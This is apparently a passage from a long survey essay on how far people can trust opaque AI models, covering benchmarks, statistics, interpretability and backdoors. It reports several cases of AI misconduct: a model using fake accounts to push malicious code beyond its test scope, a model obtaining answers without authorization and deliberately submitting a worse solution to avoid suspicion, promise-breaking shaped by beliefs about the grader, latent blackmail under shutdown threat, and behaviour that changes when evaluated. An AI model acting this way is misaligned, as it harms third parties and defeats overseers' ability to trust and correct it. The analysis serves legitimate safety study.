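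Duede and Davey trace the debate that followed. Tymoczko argued in 1979 that people know the theorem only empirically, because their belief depends on the premise that carefully written programs are reliable. Burge disagreed in 1998, comparing the computer to memory. A mathematician who remembers proving a lemma can use it without first testing their memory, unless they have a reason to doubt it. The lemma's justification is still the proof, and the memory only preserves it. Burge thought Appel and Haken could rely on their computer in the same way, because it carried out reasoning they understood and could in principle have done themselves.

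Duede and Davey agree with Burge but argue that this defence doesn't cover opaque models. They imagine a neural network that classifies graphs as four-colourable or not, and has never made a mistake in tests. If it approves all 1,834 of Appel and Haken's cases, mathematicians have strong inductive evidence for the theorem, but no a priori knowledge of it, because nobody knows what procedure the network followed. (If the network also supplied a colouring for each graph, a simple program could check that no two neighbours share a colour.)

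Their solution is to have the opaque model write a formal proof and to run a transparent proof checker on it. Humans understand every step the checker takes, so Burge's argument applies to the checker. People can then have a priori knowledge of the theorem, even if no human could read the proof or understand how the model found it.

The false disproof of Collatz makes this position harder to defend. On Burge's account, people are entitled to rely on a resource only while they have no reason to doubt it, and in July 2026 Lean's users had a reason to doubt Lean. Removing that doubt required evidence about software updates, which looks like the empirical premise Tymoczko had in mind. Burge's defenders can reply that such evidence removes a doubt without becoming part of the proof, just as a test of a mathematician's memory wouldn't become part of her proof. The dispute matters little to someone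 deciding whether to rely on a result, because Tymoczko also accepted that people know the four-colour theorem. On either view, the user needs good grounds for trusting the checker but doesn't need to understand the model.

### Answers without a complete check

All of this requires a program that can check whether an answer is right, and for most uses of language models there is no such program. Suppose a lender's model gives an applicant a 12% risk of default. Even two years later, the outcome can't show that the figure was right, because an applicant with a 40% risk might also have repaid. Doctors can sometimes confirm a diagnosis with further tests, but these take time and can be wrong. For advice, there is no specification of a good answer that a program could use to check it.

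Keles compares software to a car. An engine has a clear job, so engineers can state what would make it correct, and they can do the same for a database. There is no formula for a good seat, which depends on taste and on who sits in it, and he thinks the same is true of the parts of a program that people see and use. If an AI agent makes payments for a user, a checker could confirm before each one that the amount is below a limit and the recipient is on an approved list, but not that the payment is a good idea.

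Partial checks like this are still useful, but they can lead users to trust parts of the output that the program hasn't checked. If a model answers a tax question, a program can confirm the arithmetic, but the answer may still be wrong because the model misunderstood which deductions apply. Ammann, Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, see the specification as the hard part once proofs are easy to produce. For instance, a person might specify only that a sorting program must always return a list in increasing order. A program that discards its input and returns an empty list meets that specification, and a proof assistant would accept the proof.

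## Statistical testing of large language models

When no program can check a language model's answers, people test the model and report how often it was right. For a loan predictor, Hoeffding's inequality turns such a score into a guarantee about new applicants. The inequality requires a finished model, test cases from the same source as those the model will meet in use, and correct grading of each answer. Tests of language models often violate all three requirements, and the models may also behave differently when being graded.

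### No fixed source of prompts

A lender can sample from its applicants, but nobody can draw a random sample of the prompts a chatbot will receive next year. Those prompts depend on who uses it, which tools it can reach and what people think of asking. Evaluators therefore write prompts for the situations that worry them, and the error rate they measure applies only to those situations.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes such a test. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) asked the model Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended scope in ways that affected real people and organizations. It used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used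 Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Nine in 43 is 21%, with a 95% confidence interval from 11% to 35%. The interval applies only to further runs of the same evaluation, and it cannot be converted into a rate for ordinary users, because the model had internet access and lacked the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic puts on its general-release models.

Some users also look for prompts that make a model misbehave. Gal (2024), in *Towards a Science of AI Evaluations*, imagines asking a cooking assistant how to take french fries out of a deep fryer and how to take a cake out of an oven. Normally it answers both questions safely. If the user adds that the kitchen has no utensils, it recommends fingers for the fries. If the user adds that there are no gloves either, it also recommends bare hands for the cake. The measured risk on the same two questions thus rises from 0 to 50%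 to 100%. A user who wants assurance needs an upper limit on the true risk, but Gal concludes that such a search gives only a lower limit, because someone may always find a worse prompt.

### Wrong verdicts and leaked questions

SWE-bench Verified is a test of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. For each problem, the model gets a description and the code from before the fix, and writes a change. The model passes if the changed code passes hidden tests. Developers of leading models routinely reported their scores on SWE-bench Verified until February 2026, when OpenAI stopped and recommended that others stop too.

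OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains the decision. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4% of these problems. Most often, the hidden tests required a detail that was missing from the problem description. In one case, the tests imported a function called get_annotation, so a correct repair failed if it used another name. Other tests checked for additional repairs that the description left out.

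The 59.4% applies only to problems that o3 found hard, so it overstates the fault rate of the whole test. But it amounts to 82 problems, so at least 16% of the 500 are faulty. Three experts had checked every problem to remove faults like these when OpenAI assembled the test in 2024.

OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the answers. It had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash for up to 15 turns per problem to get them to reveal what they remembered. All three reproduced some repairs or problem descriptions. Given only the identification number of one problem, Gemini reproduced details of the problem, including the exact line numbers of the repair. A model's score on such problems is partly a score on its training data, and Hoeffding's inequality doesn't cover training scores.

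The two faults can hide each other. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from their descriptions. The hidden tests for one of them required a parameter that the model, in its written reasoning, recalled from the software's later release notes. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, but later audited it and estimated that about 30% of its problems were broken.

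### Updates after the test

Companies often update a model after a test without changing its name. In April 2025 OpenAI changed GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, and users found that it now flattered them and endorsed bad ideas. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after its release. According to the company's account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, its tests had looked good before the release and a trial with a small group of users had gone well. Some expert testers had felt that something was off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on the release measured flattery.

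A business that had tested GPT-4o in March therefore had a valid result about a model its staff no longer used. Businesses can avoid this if the provider sells access to a dated version that it promises not to change, but people who use a chatbot through its website usually can't.

### Behaviour that depends on the grader

In 2015 American regulators found that Volkswagen cars detected laboratory tests and reduced their emissions during them. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. Gal uses the case to argue that evaluators should always assume someone has an incentive to defeat the test. For language models, the incentive can come from reinforcement learning, in which a grader, such as a program or another model, rewards certain answers. The training may teach the model to do the task as its developers intend, or to work out what the grader rewards.

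A model that seeks reward and a model that does what its developers intend give the same answers whenever the grader rewards what the developers intend. To tell them apart, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, changed what a model believed about its grader by training two copies on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. In the other, the preferences were reversed. Each copy then got a programming task that it could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

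The experiment used versions of o3 from a training run without safety training. A version from late in the run broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned from the documents that the grader rewarded completion, and 9% if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. Each figure comes from about 300 trials, so chance can't explain the difference. Further training made the model's honesty depend much more on what it had learned about the grader.

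These versions of o3 were never released to the public and the model is now old, so the percentages don't apply to current products, but the problem for testing is more general. If an honest model and a model that tries to please the grader get the same passing score, ten thousand more questions of the same kind will narrow the margin of error around that score without showing which model is honest. Højmark and colleagues also cite Anthropic's report on a Claude Mythos model that got unauthorized access to the correct answers and then submitted a deliberately worse solution, reasoning that a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

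Their method is also limited because some models recognized the conflict between grader and user as a test and sided with the user for that reason. The AISI incident raises a similar doubt. Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, but XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this was due to better training or awareness of being evaluated.

### Confidence intervals for benchmark scores

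Evaluators are nonetheless using simple statistical models in a new way, to describe how often an opaque system succeeds or fails. Unlike the loan predictor, these models do not make the decisions. Rudin's objection to simple imitations of opaque models does not apply to them, because nobody uses them to explain a particular answer.

The simplest one treats each test question as a toss of the same biased coin. For a score s on n questions, the 95% margin is about

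1.96 × √(s(1 − s)/n)

The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before OpenAI abandoned the test. With 500 problems, the 95% margins of error for these scores are 3.8 and 3.4 points. If the scores are independent, the margin for their difference is the square root of the sum of the squared margins, or 5.1 points, so the 6.0-point rise is slightly more than chance would easily explain.

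Two corrections to the margin of error have opposite effects. Both models answered the same problems, and comparing them problem by problem usually narrows the margin for the difference between their scores. But the problems come from only 12 software projects, and a model that knows a project well will tend to solve several of its problems, so the results are not independent and the margin should be wider. If the problems were spread evenly over the projects and results within a project had a correlation of just 0.05, the margin for the score of 80.9% would grow from 3.4 to 6.0 points. Evan Miller of Anthropic recommends both corrections in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) and reports that allowing for groups of related questions can more than triple the margin on popular tests.

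The later audit shows that these formulas capture little of the uncertainty. The 31 nearly impossible problems that GPT-5.2 solved are worth 6.2 points, slightly more than the six-month rise. Leaked answers could therefore have mattered as much as any real improvement, though this doesn't prove that they caused the rise. A confidence interval accounts for chance in the selection of test questions, but it assumes that the verdicts are right and the questions are new to the model.

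### Success against task length

METR, a nonprofit organization that evaluates AI models, wanted a measure that would not become useless whenever models mastered a test. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), Kwa, West and colleagues assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software, and timed or estimated how long skilled people needed for each. For every AI model they fitted a logistic regression with a single predictor, the length of the task:

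p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)), where s = β × log₂(h/t)

Here p is the model's probability of success on a task, t is the time people need to complete it, and h is the model's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. The number β sets how quickly p falls as tasks get longer.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a horizon of 59 minutes and succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about 15 minutes. These two points give a β of about 0.70. For a task that takes people two hours:

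1. log₂(59/120) is −1.02, because the task is about twice as long as the horizon.
2. s is 0.70 × −1.02, or −0.72.
3. p is 1/(1 + e^0.72), or 33%.

The model should therefore complete about a third of such tasks.

The curve rests on the assumptions that human time determines how hard a task is for an AI model and that the tasks people will assign resemble those in the collection. Forecasting also requires assuming that horizons will keep growing at the same rate. From 2019 to early 2025, they doubled about every seven months. At that pace, the leading horizon a year after Claude 3.7 Sonnet would have been a little over three hours. METR's first estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, was about 14.5 hours, with a 95% interval from 6 to 98 hours. Growth had continued, but much faster than the long-run trend. Kwa and colleagues had noted that progress might have accelerated in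 2024, and a doubling time of four months would have given about 8 hours, which is inside the interval.

The interval is wide because few tasks in the collection are long enough for the best models to fail. Fitting a logistic curve requires both successes and failures, since a model that completes every task could have any horizon beyond the length of the longest task. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper limit on the model's capabilities.

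Human time can also be a poor guide to difficulty. According to a progress report by METR (2026), AI agents can now rebuild some complex programs without seeing the source code, work that would take people weeks. Such work may be easier for an agent than its length suggests if the agent can keep comparing its program's behaviour with the original's. A horizon measured on one kind of task may therefore be far too short for another kind, and too long for tasks where the agent gets no feedback on its progress.

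### Forecasts of rare behaviour

A developer may care most about behaviour that is too rare to appear in a test. By the rule of three, a million harmless answers are still consistent with a harmful-answer rate of three in a million. At that rate, a service that handles a billion prompts a day would give 3,000 harmful answers daily.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extract more information from each prompt by estimating the probability that the model misbehaves, rather than recording only whether it did. For a particular harmful text, they multiply the model's probabilities for each token, which gives the chance that the model writes that text, even if the chance is one in a trillion. For less specific behaviour, they sample many answers to the same prompt.

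They then study how the largest of these probabilities grows as the number of prompts, n, increases. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to predict record floods, suggests this relation:

−log₁₀(largest probability) ≈ C × n^(−k)

C and k are estimated from the most dangerous prompts in the test. Suppose the largest probability is 10⁻¹² among 100 prompts and 10⁻⁶ among 10,000. Increasing the number of prompts a hundredfold has halved the exponent, from −12 to −6. If the relation continues to hold, the largest probability is 10⁻³ among a million prompts and 10^(−1.5), about 3%, among 100 million. An ordinary test with 10,000 prompts would almost certainly have found nothing, but the forecast is that widespread use will turn up a prompt that triggers the behaviour about 3% of the time.

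These forecasts assume that the prompts in use come from the same source as the test prompts, and that the fitted curve holds far beyond its data. Jones and colleagues checked the second assumption by forecasting for up to a thousand times as many prompts as they had used to fit the curve. In their experiments on dangerous chemical and biological information, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the measured risk, which is a good record for extrapolating that far. But the extra prompts came from the same generators as the first ones, so the experiments didn't test the first assumption, which any attacker who searches for bad prompts will violate.

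### A proved lower limit on false statements

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, prove a theorem that sets a minimum on a model's errors, where a generalization bound sets a maximum. It connects writing answers with an apparently easier task, judging whether a given answer is valid. Half the answers in this yes/no test are valid ones from the training source, and the other half are false answers picked at random. The theorem is:

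rate of false statements ≥ 2 × error on the yes/no test − V/E − δ

V is the number of valid answers to a question, and E is the number of false ones. The term δ measures miscalibration, which the proof defines precisely.

1. Turn the language model into a judge that accepts an answer if the model gives it a probability above 1/E.
2. Suppose the judge wrongly accepts a share a of the false answers. There are aE of them, and the model writes each with a probability above 1/E, so it writes one of them at least a share a of the time.
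3. Suppose the judge wrongly rejects valid answers that make up a share b of the training text. If the model is calibrated, it writes answers from below the cut-off about as often as they occur in that text, and δ is the difference between the two rates. Valid answers can account for at most V/E of what it writes there, because there are only V of them and each has a probability of at most 1/E. The rest, at least b − V/E − δ, is false.
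4. The model's rate of false statements is therefore at least a + b − V/E − δ. The judge's error on the test is (a + b)/2, which gives the theorem.

A question about someone's birthday has two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know", and 364 false ones, so V/E, the ratio of valid to false answers, is about 0.5%. If the judge is wrong 10% of the time and δ is 1%, the model gives a false birthday at least 18.5% of the time. Birthdays follow no pattern that a model could learn, so those it has rarely seen are hard to judge. A related theorem implies that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a calibrated model will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

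The proof assumes that the training text contains no falsehoods, and falsehoods in real text would only add to the model's errors. The more important condition is calibration, meaning a small δ. Kalai and colleagues argue that the first stage of training, predicting text, tends to achieve this, but later training can increase δ. A model that always answers "I don't know" makes no false statements, which is consistent with the theorem because its δ is very large. So the theorem doesn't prove that every language model must give false answers, though people sometimes read it that way. Conformal factuality filters also abstain when they delete doubtful claims.

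Kalai and colleagues argue that models still guess so often because of how they are tested. Most of the popular tests give one point for a right answer and none for either a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. Under that rule, a model that doesn't know someone's birthday maximizes its expected score by guessing a date, even if its chance of being right is 1 in 365. They recommend that tests deduct points for wrong answers and announce the deduction in advance.

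### A certificate for one recommendation

All these methods describe averages, maxima or trends, but a person making a decision wants to know about one piece of advice, and often nobody finds out whether it was right. *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations*, by Vardi and Sedoc, proposes a "reliance certificate" for such cases. The certificate reports how far the question can change before the model's recommendation changes, but does not estimate whether the recommendation is correct.

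Suppose a bakery asks a language model whether to lease or buy a delivery van, and the model recommends leasing. A second language model writes variations of the question, and the first model answers them repeatedly. The category depends on the first kind of variation that reverses the recommendation.

| What changes | Example | Category if the recommendation reverses |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Ask again | No Warrant |
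| Only the presentation | Put "buy" before "lease" | No Warrant |
| The question becomes more specific | The van will cover 40,000 miles a year | Conditional Warrant |
| The question becomes broader or moves to a related situation | The firm needs a lorry | Basic Warrant |

If nothing reverses the recommendation, it has Strong Warrant. Conditional Warrant may be the most useful result, because the variation that reversed the recommendation shows the baker which fact to find out before signing anything.

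Vardi and Sedoc tested the certificate on 100 choices across 22 topics, and on 40 more whose correct category experts had decided in advance. For all six models tested on the 40 choices, the average category never fell as the experts' category rose, and the trend was statistically significant for five. On the 100 choices, people agreed with one another more often about recommendations with stronger certificates. This held for all seven models and was significant for six, even after the researchers adjusted for each choice's difficulty. The certificates also contained information that the models' stated confidence did not.

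However, a model can be consistently wrong, just as people can agree on something false. A model that has learned a common misconception will repeat it in every variation and earn the top category. The certificate also depends on which variations count as reasonable, which Vardi and Sedoc deliberately leave undefined. A No Warrant result is safer to act on. If swapping the order of two options reverses the advice about vans, the baker has good reason to ignore it, whether or not it is correct.

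### METR's review of Anthropic's risk argument

Nobody can wait for a record of failures before assessing the most serious risk. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that catastrophic harm from misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, was unlikely as of July. One of its main claims is that severe misalignment that appears across many situations but has gone unnoticed is "very unlikely". The report bases this claim on experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce bad behaviour, an examination of how the company trained the models in question, and the results of alignment tests.

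Individually, these arguments support conclusions ranging from "somewhat unlikely" to "unlikely". Combining them into "very unlikely" is reasonable if they would not all fail for the same reason. But a model that recognizes tests could weaken more than one of them, since people also relied on tests to judge the earlier models. Anthropic acknowledges as a limitation of its argument that models may be more aware of being evaluated than it believes.

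METR reviewed this argument in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, describe their review as relatively lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it, but did neither. METR did not change its conclusions in response to Anthropic's comments.

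METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because of the company's safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led METR to think the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

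The argument that a model poses little risk because its capabilities are limited stops holding as models improve, and METR had already failed to find an upper limit for Mythos 5 in its June tests. In an earlier review of the risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) had also accepted that the risk was very low, though it found several of the supporting claims weak. It relied partly on the weeks in which people had used the model without a major incident. By October, after AISI's report on Mythos 5, it was harder to cite a lack of major incidents as evidence for Anthropic's newer models.

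Better evidence about models' aims would require better methods. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, the AI researcher Cotra (2026) writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model would try to undermine human control, and that good scores on alignment tests may show only that training taught models to pass them. Jurkovic and colleagues were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected the risk if it had been higher. Jacovi and colleagues hold that trust is warranted only if it would change if the system got worse. By that standard, this doubt is a reason to withhold trust in the models' aims, even if those aims are harmless.

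## Looking inside opaque models

A model that does what its developers intend can get the same test score as one that behaves well only when it recognizes a test. But the two must compute their answers differently somewhere, so researchers have looked for the difference inside the model.

### What people know about a large model

The developers of a language model can list every number in it and repeat every multiplication. They also know the training objective, because they chose it. But they don't know what procedure the arithmetic carries out. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn".

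How a network computes its answers matters to users. Suppose a network correctly adds any two whole numbers below 100. It may have stored all 10,000 sums, or it may add column by column and carry. Only the second method gives users any reason to expect correct answers for larger numbers.

Opacity comes in degrees and depends on who is examining the model. A language model's developer can examine and alter its internal activity, while a customer who uses it through a website sees only text. People can also understand how a model handles one kind of prompt without knowing how it handles another.

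### Explanations added afterwards

A post-hoc explanation describes an opaque model's behaviour in simpler terms without changing the model. LIME, a widely used method from 2016, explains one prediction at a time.

1. Make up many cases similar to the one in question by changing some of its facts.
2. Run the opaque model on each of them.
3. Fit a linear formula to the model's outputs, giving more weight to the most similar cases.
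4. Present the formula's coefficients as the reasons for the prediction.

Suppose a lender's opaque model puts the risk of default at 10% for applicants who owe up to $23,000 and at 50% for those who owe more. An applicant owes $24,000. The explanation uses five made-up applicants with equal weights to keep the arithmetic short.

| Debt | Model's risk | Risk from the fitted line |
|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | 10% | 10% |
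| $22,000 | 10% | 22% |
| $24,000 | 50% | 34% |
| $26,000 | 50% | 46% |
| $28,000 | 50% | 58% |

The line accounts for 75% of the variation in the model's outputs, but it is a poor guide to what would happen if the applicant's debt changed. On the line, each extra $1,000 of debt adds 6 points of risk. In the model, her risk falls by 40 points if she pays off $1,000 and doesn't change if she borrows another $4,000. If the made-up debts had been between $23,500 and $24,500 instead, the line would be flat, which would suggest that debt is irrelevant.

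Made-up cases may also be unlike any real person, such as a 20-year-old with 15 years in the same job. A dishonest lender could build a model that detects such cases and treats them fairly while discriminating against real applicants. LIME would then describe the fair behaviour.

### A faithful explanation can still mislead

Better methods might remove these errors. But scientists often take an explanation of a model that predicts well as evidence of how the world works, and Oh and Jin (2026) argue in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* that this inference fails even if the predictions and the explanation are perfect.

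The clearest case for looking inside opaque models is a 2021 study by DeGrave and colleagues of neural networks that detected Covid-19 from chest X-rays. The networks did well on held-out images but lost about half their performance at new hospitals. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect the output, showed that the networks relied partly on the image's edges and on the markers that distinguish left from right. The researchers confirmed that the markers mattered by swapping them between positive and negative images, which changed the output far more than swapping random patches of the same size. The positive and negative images had come from different sources, and the markers helped to identify the source.

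A saliency map highlights a marker in the corner of an X-ray the same way it highlights a cloudy patch on a lung. The reader has to know about X-rays and where the images came from to see that the marker is a shortcut and the patch is a symptom. Doctors who read the pneumonia model likewise needed to know that asthma is dangerous.

Testing a model at new hospitals doesn't expose every shortcut. Suppose radiographers position sick patients differently from healthy ones everywhere that anyone can test. A model that detects the position and a model that detects the disease then give the same answers on every available image. An image of a sick patient in a healthy patient's position would distinguish the two models, but the data contains none. To tell them apart, someone has to edit an image or find a ward that positions everyone alike, and must already know enough about the disease to do so.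 Even a model that was right on every possible input might reach its answers by steps that have no counterpart in the disease, because different mechanisms can produce identical outputs.

The argument is sound, but it concerns what scientists may conclude about nature. Oh and Jin accept that a good record can justify relying on a model's predictions. For someone deciding whether to use the X-ray networks, a faithful explanation is valuable because it reveals their reliance on markers before a new hospital uses them.

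### Tracing the computation in a language model

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to reverse-engineer a network's internal computation. Reading the units one by one doesn't work, because a single unit typically responds to several unrelated things. The likely reason is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has units and so spreads each concept over many of them.

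Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, got around this for Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They trained a substitute for part of the network, with 30 million "features" in place of the original units. Few features are active at once, and many correspond to a recognizable concept. They then traced which features influenced which others as the model answered a prompt.

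In one test, researchers asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model could have memorized the answer, Austin, or worked it out in two steps. The trace showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce Austin. To check this in the original model, the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated features for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". The model did use the two-step route, though it also used a direct association between Dallas and Austin. In another test, the model wrote a couplet ending in "rabbit", and features for that word were active before it began the second line.

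These results show that particular mechanisms exist, but not how common they are. Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then captured only a small part of what the model was doing. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, a case study from November 2026, notes that most of the field's successful explanations come from narrow tasks with fixed inputs.

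With a newer method, researchers look for words instead of features. For each word in the model's vocabulary, they find the pattern of internal activity that makes the model more likely to produce that word later. They can then list the words whose patterns are active at any moment. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) gives the example of asking a model how many legs the animal that spins webs has. The pattern for "spider" became active, although the word appeared in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers replaced that pattern with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6.

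These patterns make up less than a tenth of the model's internal activity. When the researchers removed them, the model still wrote fluently and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before, but its ability to reason in several steps almost disappeared. Neel Nanda, who leads a team at Google DeepMind, replicated some of the findings on another model.

The method has also produced evidence about a safety test that the model's answers alone could not provide. In the test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 manages a company's email and finds out that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. The model never resorted to blackmail. But the patterns for "fake" and "fictional" were active before it began writing, and when the researchers switched off these and related patterns, it sometimes threatened blackmail. Switching patterns off may affect more than the model's ability to recognize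 a test, but the result is a good reason to doubt that the model would behave as well in a real situation.

A third method describes a model's internal activity in whole sentences. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes training one copy of a model to write these descriptions and another to reconstruct the activity from them. Training rewards descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction. On 26% of SWE-bench Verified problems, the descriptions suggested that Claude was aware of being tested, compared with less than 1% of real conversations.

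The researchers also tried the method on a model that colleagues had deliberately given a hidden motive. Auditors who had the descriptions but not the training data identified the motive in 12–15% of attempts, compared with less than 3% for auditors without the descriptions. Even with the descriptions, auditors missed the motive at least 85% of the time, so a search that finds nothing is weak evidence that a model has no hidden motive.

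The descriptions can also be false. One quoted a phrase about a white jacket that was not in the text. Anyone can check such a claim against the text, but claims about the model's reasoning are much harder to check. Anthropic therefore looks for themes that recur across descriptions and tries to confirm them by other methods.

### Language models trained to be readable

Rudin's advice to build readable models instead of explaining opaque ones has been hard to follow for language. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI tried to follow it in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). They trained small transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, on Python code. They forced most of the weights, the numbers that connect one unit to another, to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero.

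For each of 20 simple tasks, the researchers searched for the smallest circuit, or part of the network, that could do the task alone. The circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. The circuit for one task, closing a quotation with the right mark, single or double, has nine connections. One unit detects a quotation mark, another registers which kind it is, and a later part of the network copies that information to the end of the text. The model still did its tasks when the researchers froze everything outside the relevant circuit at its average value, but did badly when they froze the circuit instead.

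Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It measures how deeply the lists are nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted from this that a long list would dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. When they tested it, the model made the mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. The successful prediction is strong evidence that they had understood the circuit.

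Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing, both to train and to run, as ordinary models of the same ability. In the pneumonia data, by contrast, the readable additive model was at least as accurate as the opaque models. Gao and colleagues also found it hard to keep circuits readable in models with more than tens of millions of non-zero weights, and each of the three circuits they studied closely took about a day of a researcher's time. They think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the leading ones, and hope instead to use them to find patterns that recur in ordinary networks.

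*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that people can explain a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights individually, far more than in an ordinary model. But a weight can belong to many circuits, so knowing its role in one task isn't enough to know what it does in others.

### Turning an explanation into a proof

The experiments above check an explanation on selected prompts. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) instead uses an explanation to prove how accurate a network is over all its inputs.

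Researchers trained 151 tiny transformers to name the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. On average, the networks were right on 99.92% of the 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs. Each network works by attention, which takes a weighted average of contributions from the four numbers. The weight on a number grows about 3.4-fold each time the number goes up by one, so if the input contains 30 and 25, the 30 gets about 480 times as much weight as the 25. The network then copies the number that got the most weight.

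The simplest way to prove the network's accuracy is to run it on every input, but understanding the network makes a shorter proof possible. Because attention averages, having both 5 and 12 in the input 5, 30, 12, 7 can't be worse than having only the more harmful of the two. So if the network is right on every version that keeps the 30 and the final 7 but doesn't contain both 5 and 12, it must be right on the original. The proof therefore only has to check inputs with at most three different numbers.

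An even shorter proof uses the fact that attention increases with a number's size. It groups all numbers well below the largest and assumes the worst case for them.

| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Arithmetic operations |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 99.9% | 140 trillion |
| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | 95.3% | 34 million |
| Also group the smaller numbers | 70.2% | 2 million |

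The guarantee weakens because a real network matches its explanation only approximately. Anyone proving a guarantee has to assume that the leftover errors combine in the worst possible way, unless they can show otherwise. In one part of the network, this assumption made the upper limit on the combined error orders of magnitude larger than the actual error. Treating the errors in another part more crudely lowered the guaranteed accuracy to 0.0003%.

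A held-out test of 10,000 random inputs would support an accuracy of about 98.5% with 95% confidence, which is higher than either of the shorter proofs guarantees. But a proof's guarantee is certain, and the first of the shorter proofs can also establish that the network is right on a particular input, which an average can't do. The proofs also give a way to grade explanations, because for proofs of the same length, Gross and colleagues got higher guarantees from explanations that matched the network more closely.

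Researchers had to write these proofs by hand for each model and task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines how to generate them from a crosscoder, a tool that learns one set of features for many layers of a network. The main experiments used a 33-million-parameter language model that writes children's stories. The errors were too large to give a useful guarantee about the whole model, but the bounds within single layers of one type were not vacuous.

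Others have proved narrower claims. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses the verifier α,β-CROWN to find circuits with guarantees that hold over a region of inputs, so its method works only on networks the verifier can handle. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* tests whether an attention mechanism found on one input persists when the input changes slightly, and demonstrates this for up to four layers of an artificial transformer.

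### Flaws that no efficient inspection can find

Inspection is harder if someone has tried to defeat it. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays another company to train its loan classifier. The company plants a backdoor, a hidden flaw that only someone with a secret key can exploit. The holder of the key can get any application approved by changing it slightly, for example in the last digits of the loan amount.

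Goldwasser and colleagues prove that such a flaw can be undetectable, in two senses:

- For any classifier, an inspector who can only submit inputs and see outputs cannot find even one input on which the flawed version differs from the original.
- For certain simple networks, including some with a single layer of ReLU units between input and output, even an inspector with every weight and all the training data cannot tell a flawed network from an honest one.

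Both results apply to inspectors with a realistic amount of computing time. They also assume that certain mathematical problems have no efficient solution. Modern cryptography depends on similar assumptions.

A held-out test still gives the right error rate for ordinary applicants, because applications altered with the key almost never occur by chance. But the theorem undermines assurance that no input will cause a failure. Suppose a training method normally produces robust networks, and someone can plant an undetectable flaw in them. If an efficient verifier could prove the networks without the flaw robust, it could also be used to detect the flaw, because it would fail to prove the flawed networks robust. Since the flaw is undetectable, no such verifier can exist for that method.

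A flaw like this could not stay hidden in the loan predictor, because its fourteen coefficients show how far any change to an application can move the score, and a slight change moves it only slightly.

The theorem concerns flaws that someone planted on purpose, so it doesn't show that inspection is useless for large models. An honest developer's model may have faults that interpretability can find. The version of the theorem in which inspectors can see every weight covers only simple networks. Researchers have since extended it to language models, but *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes the extension as far from practical.

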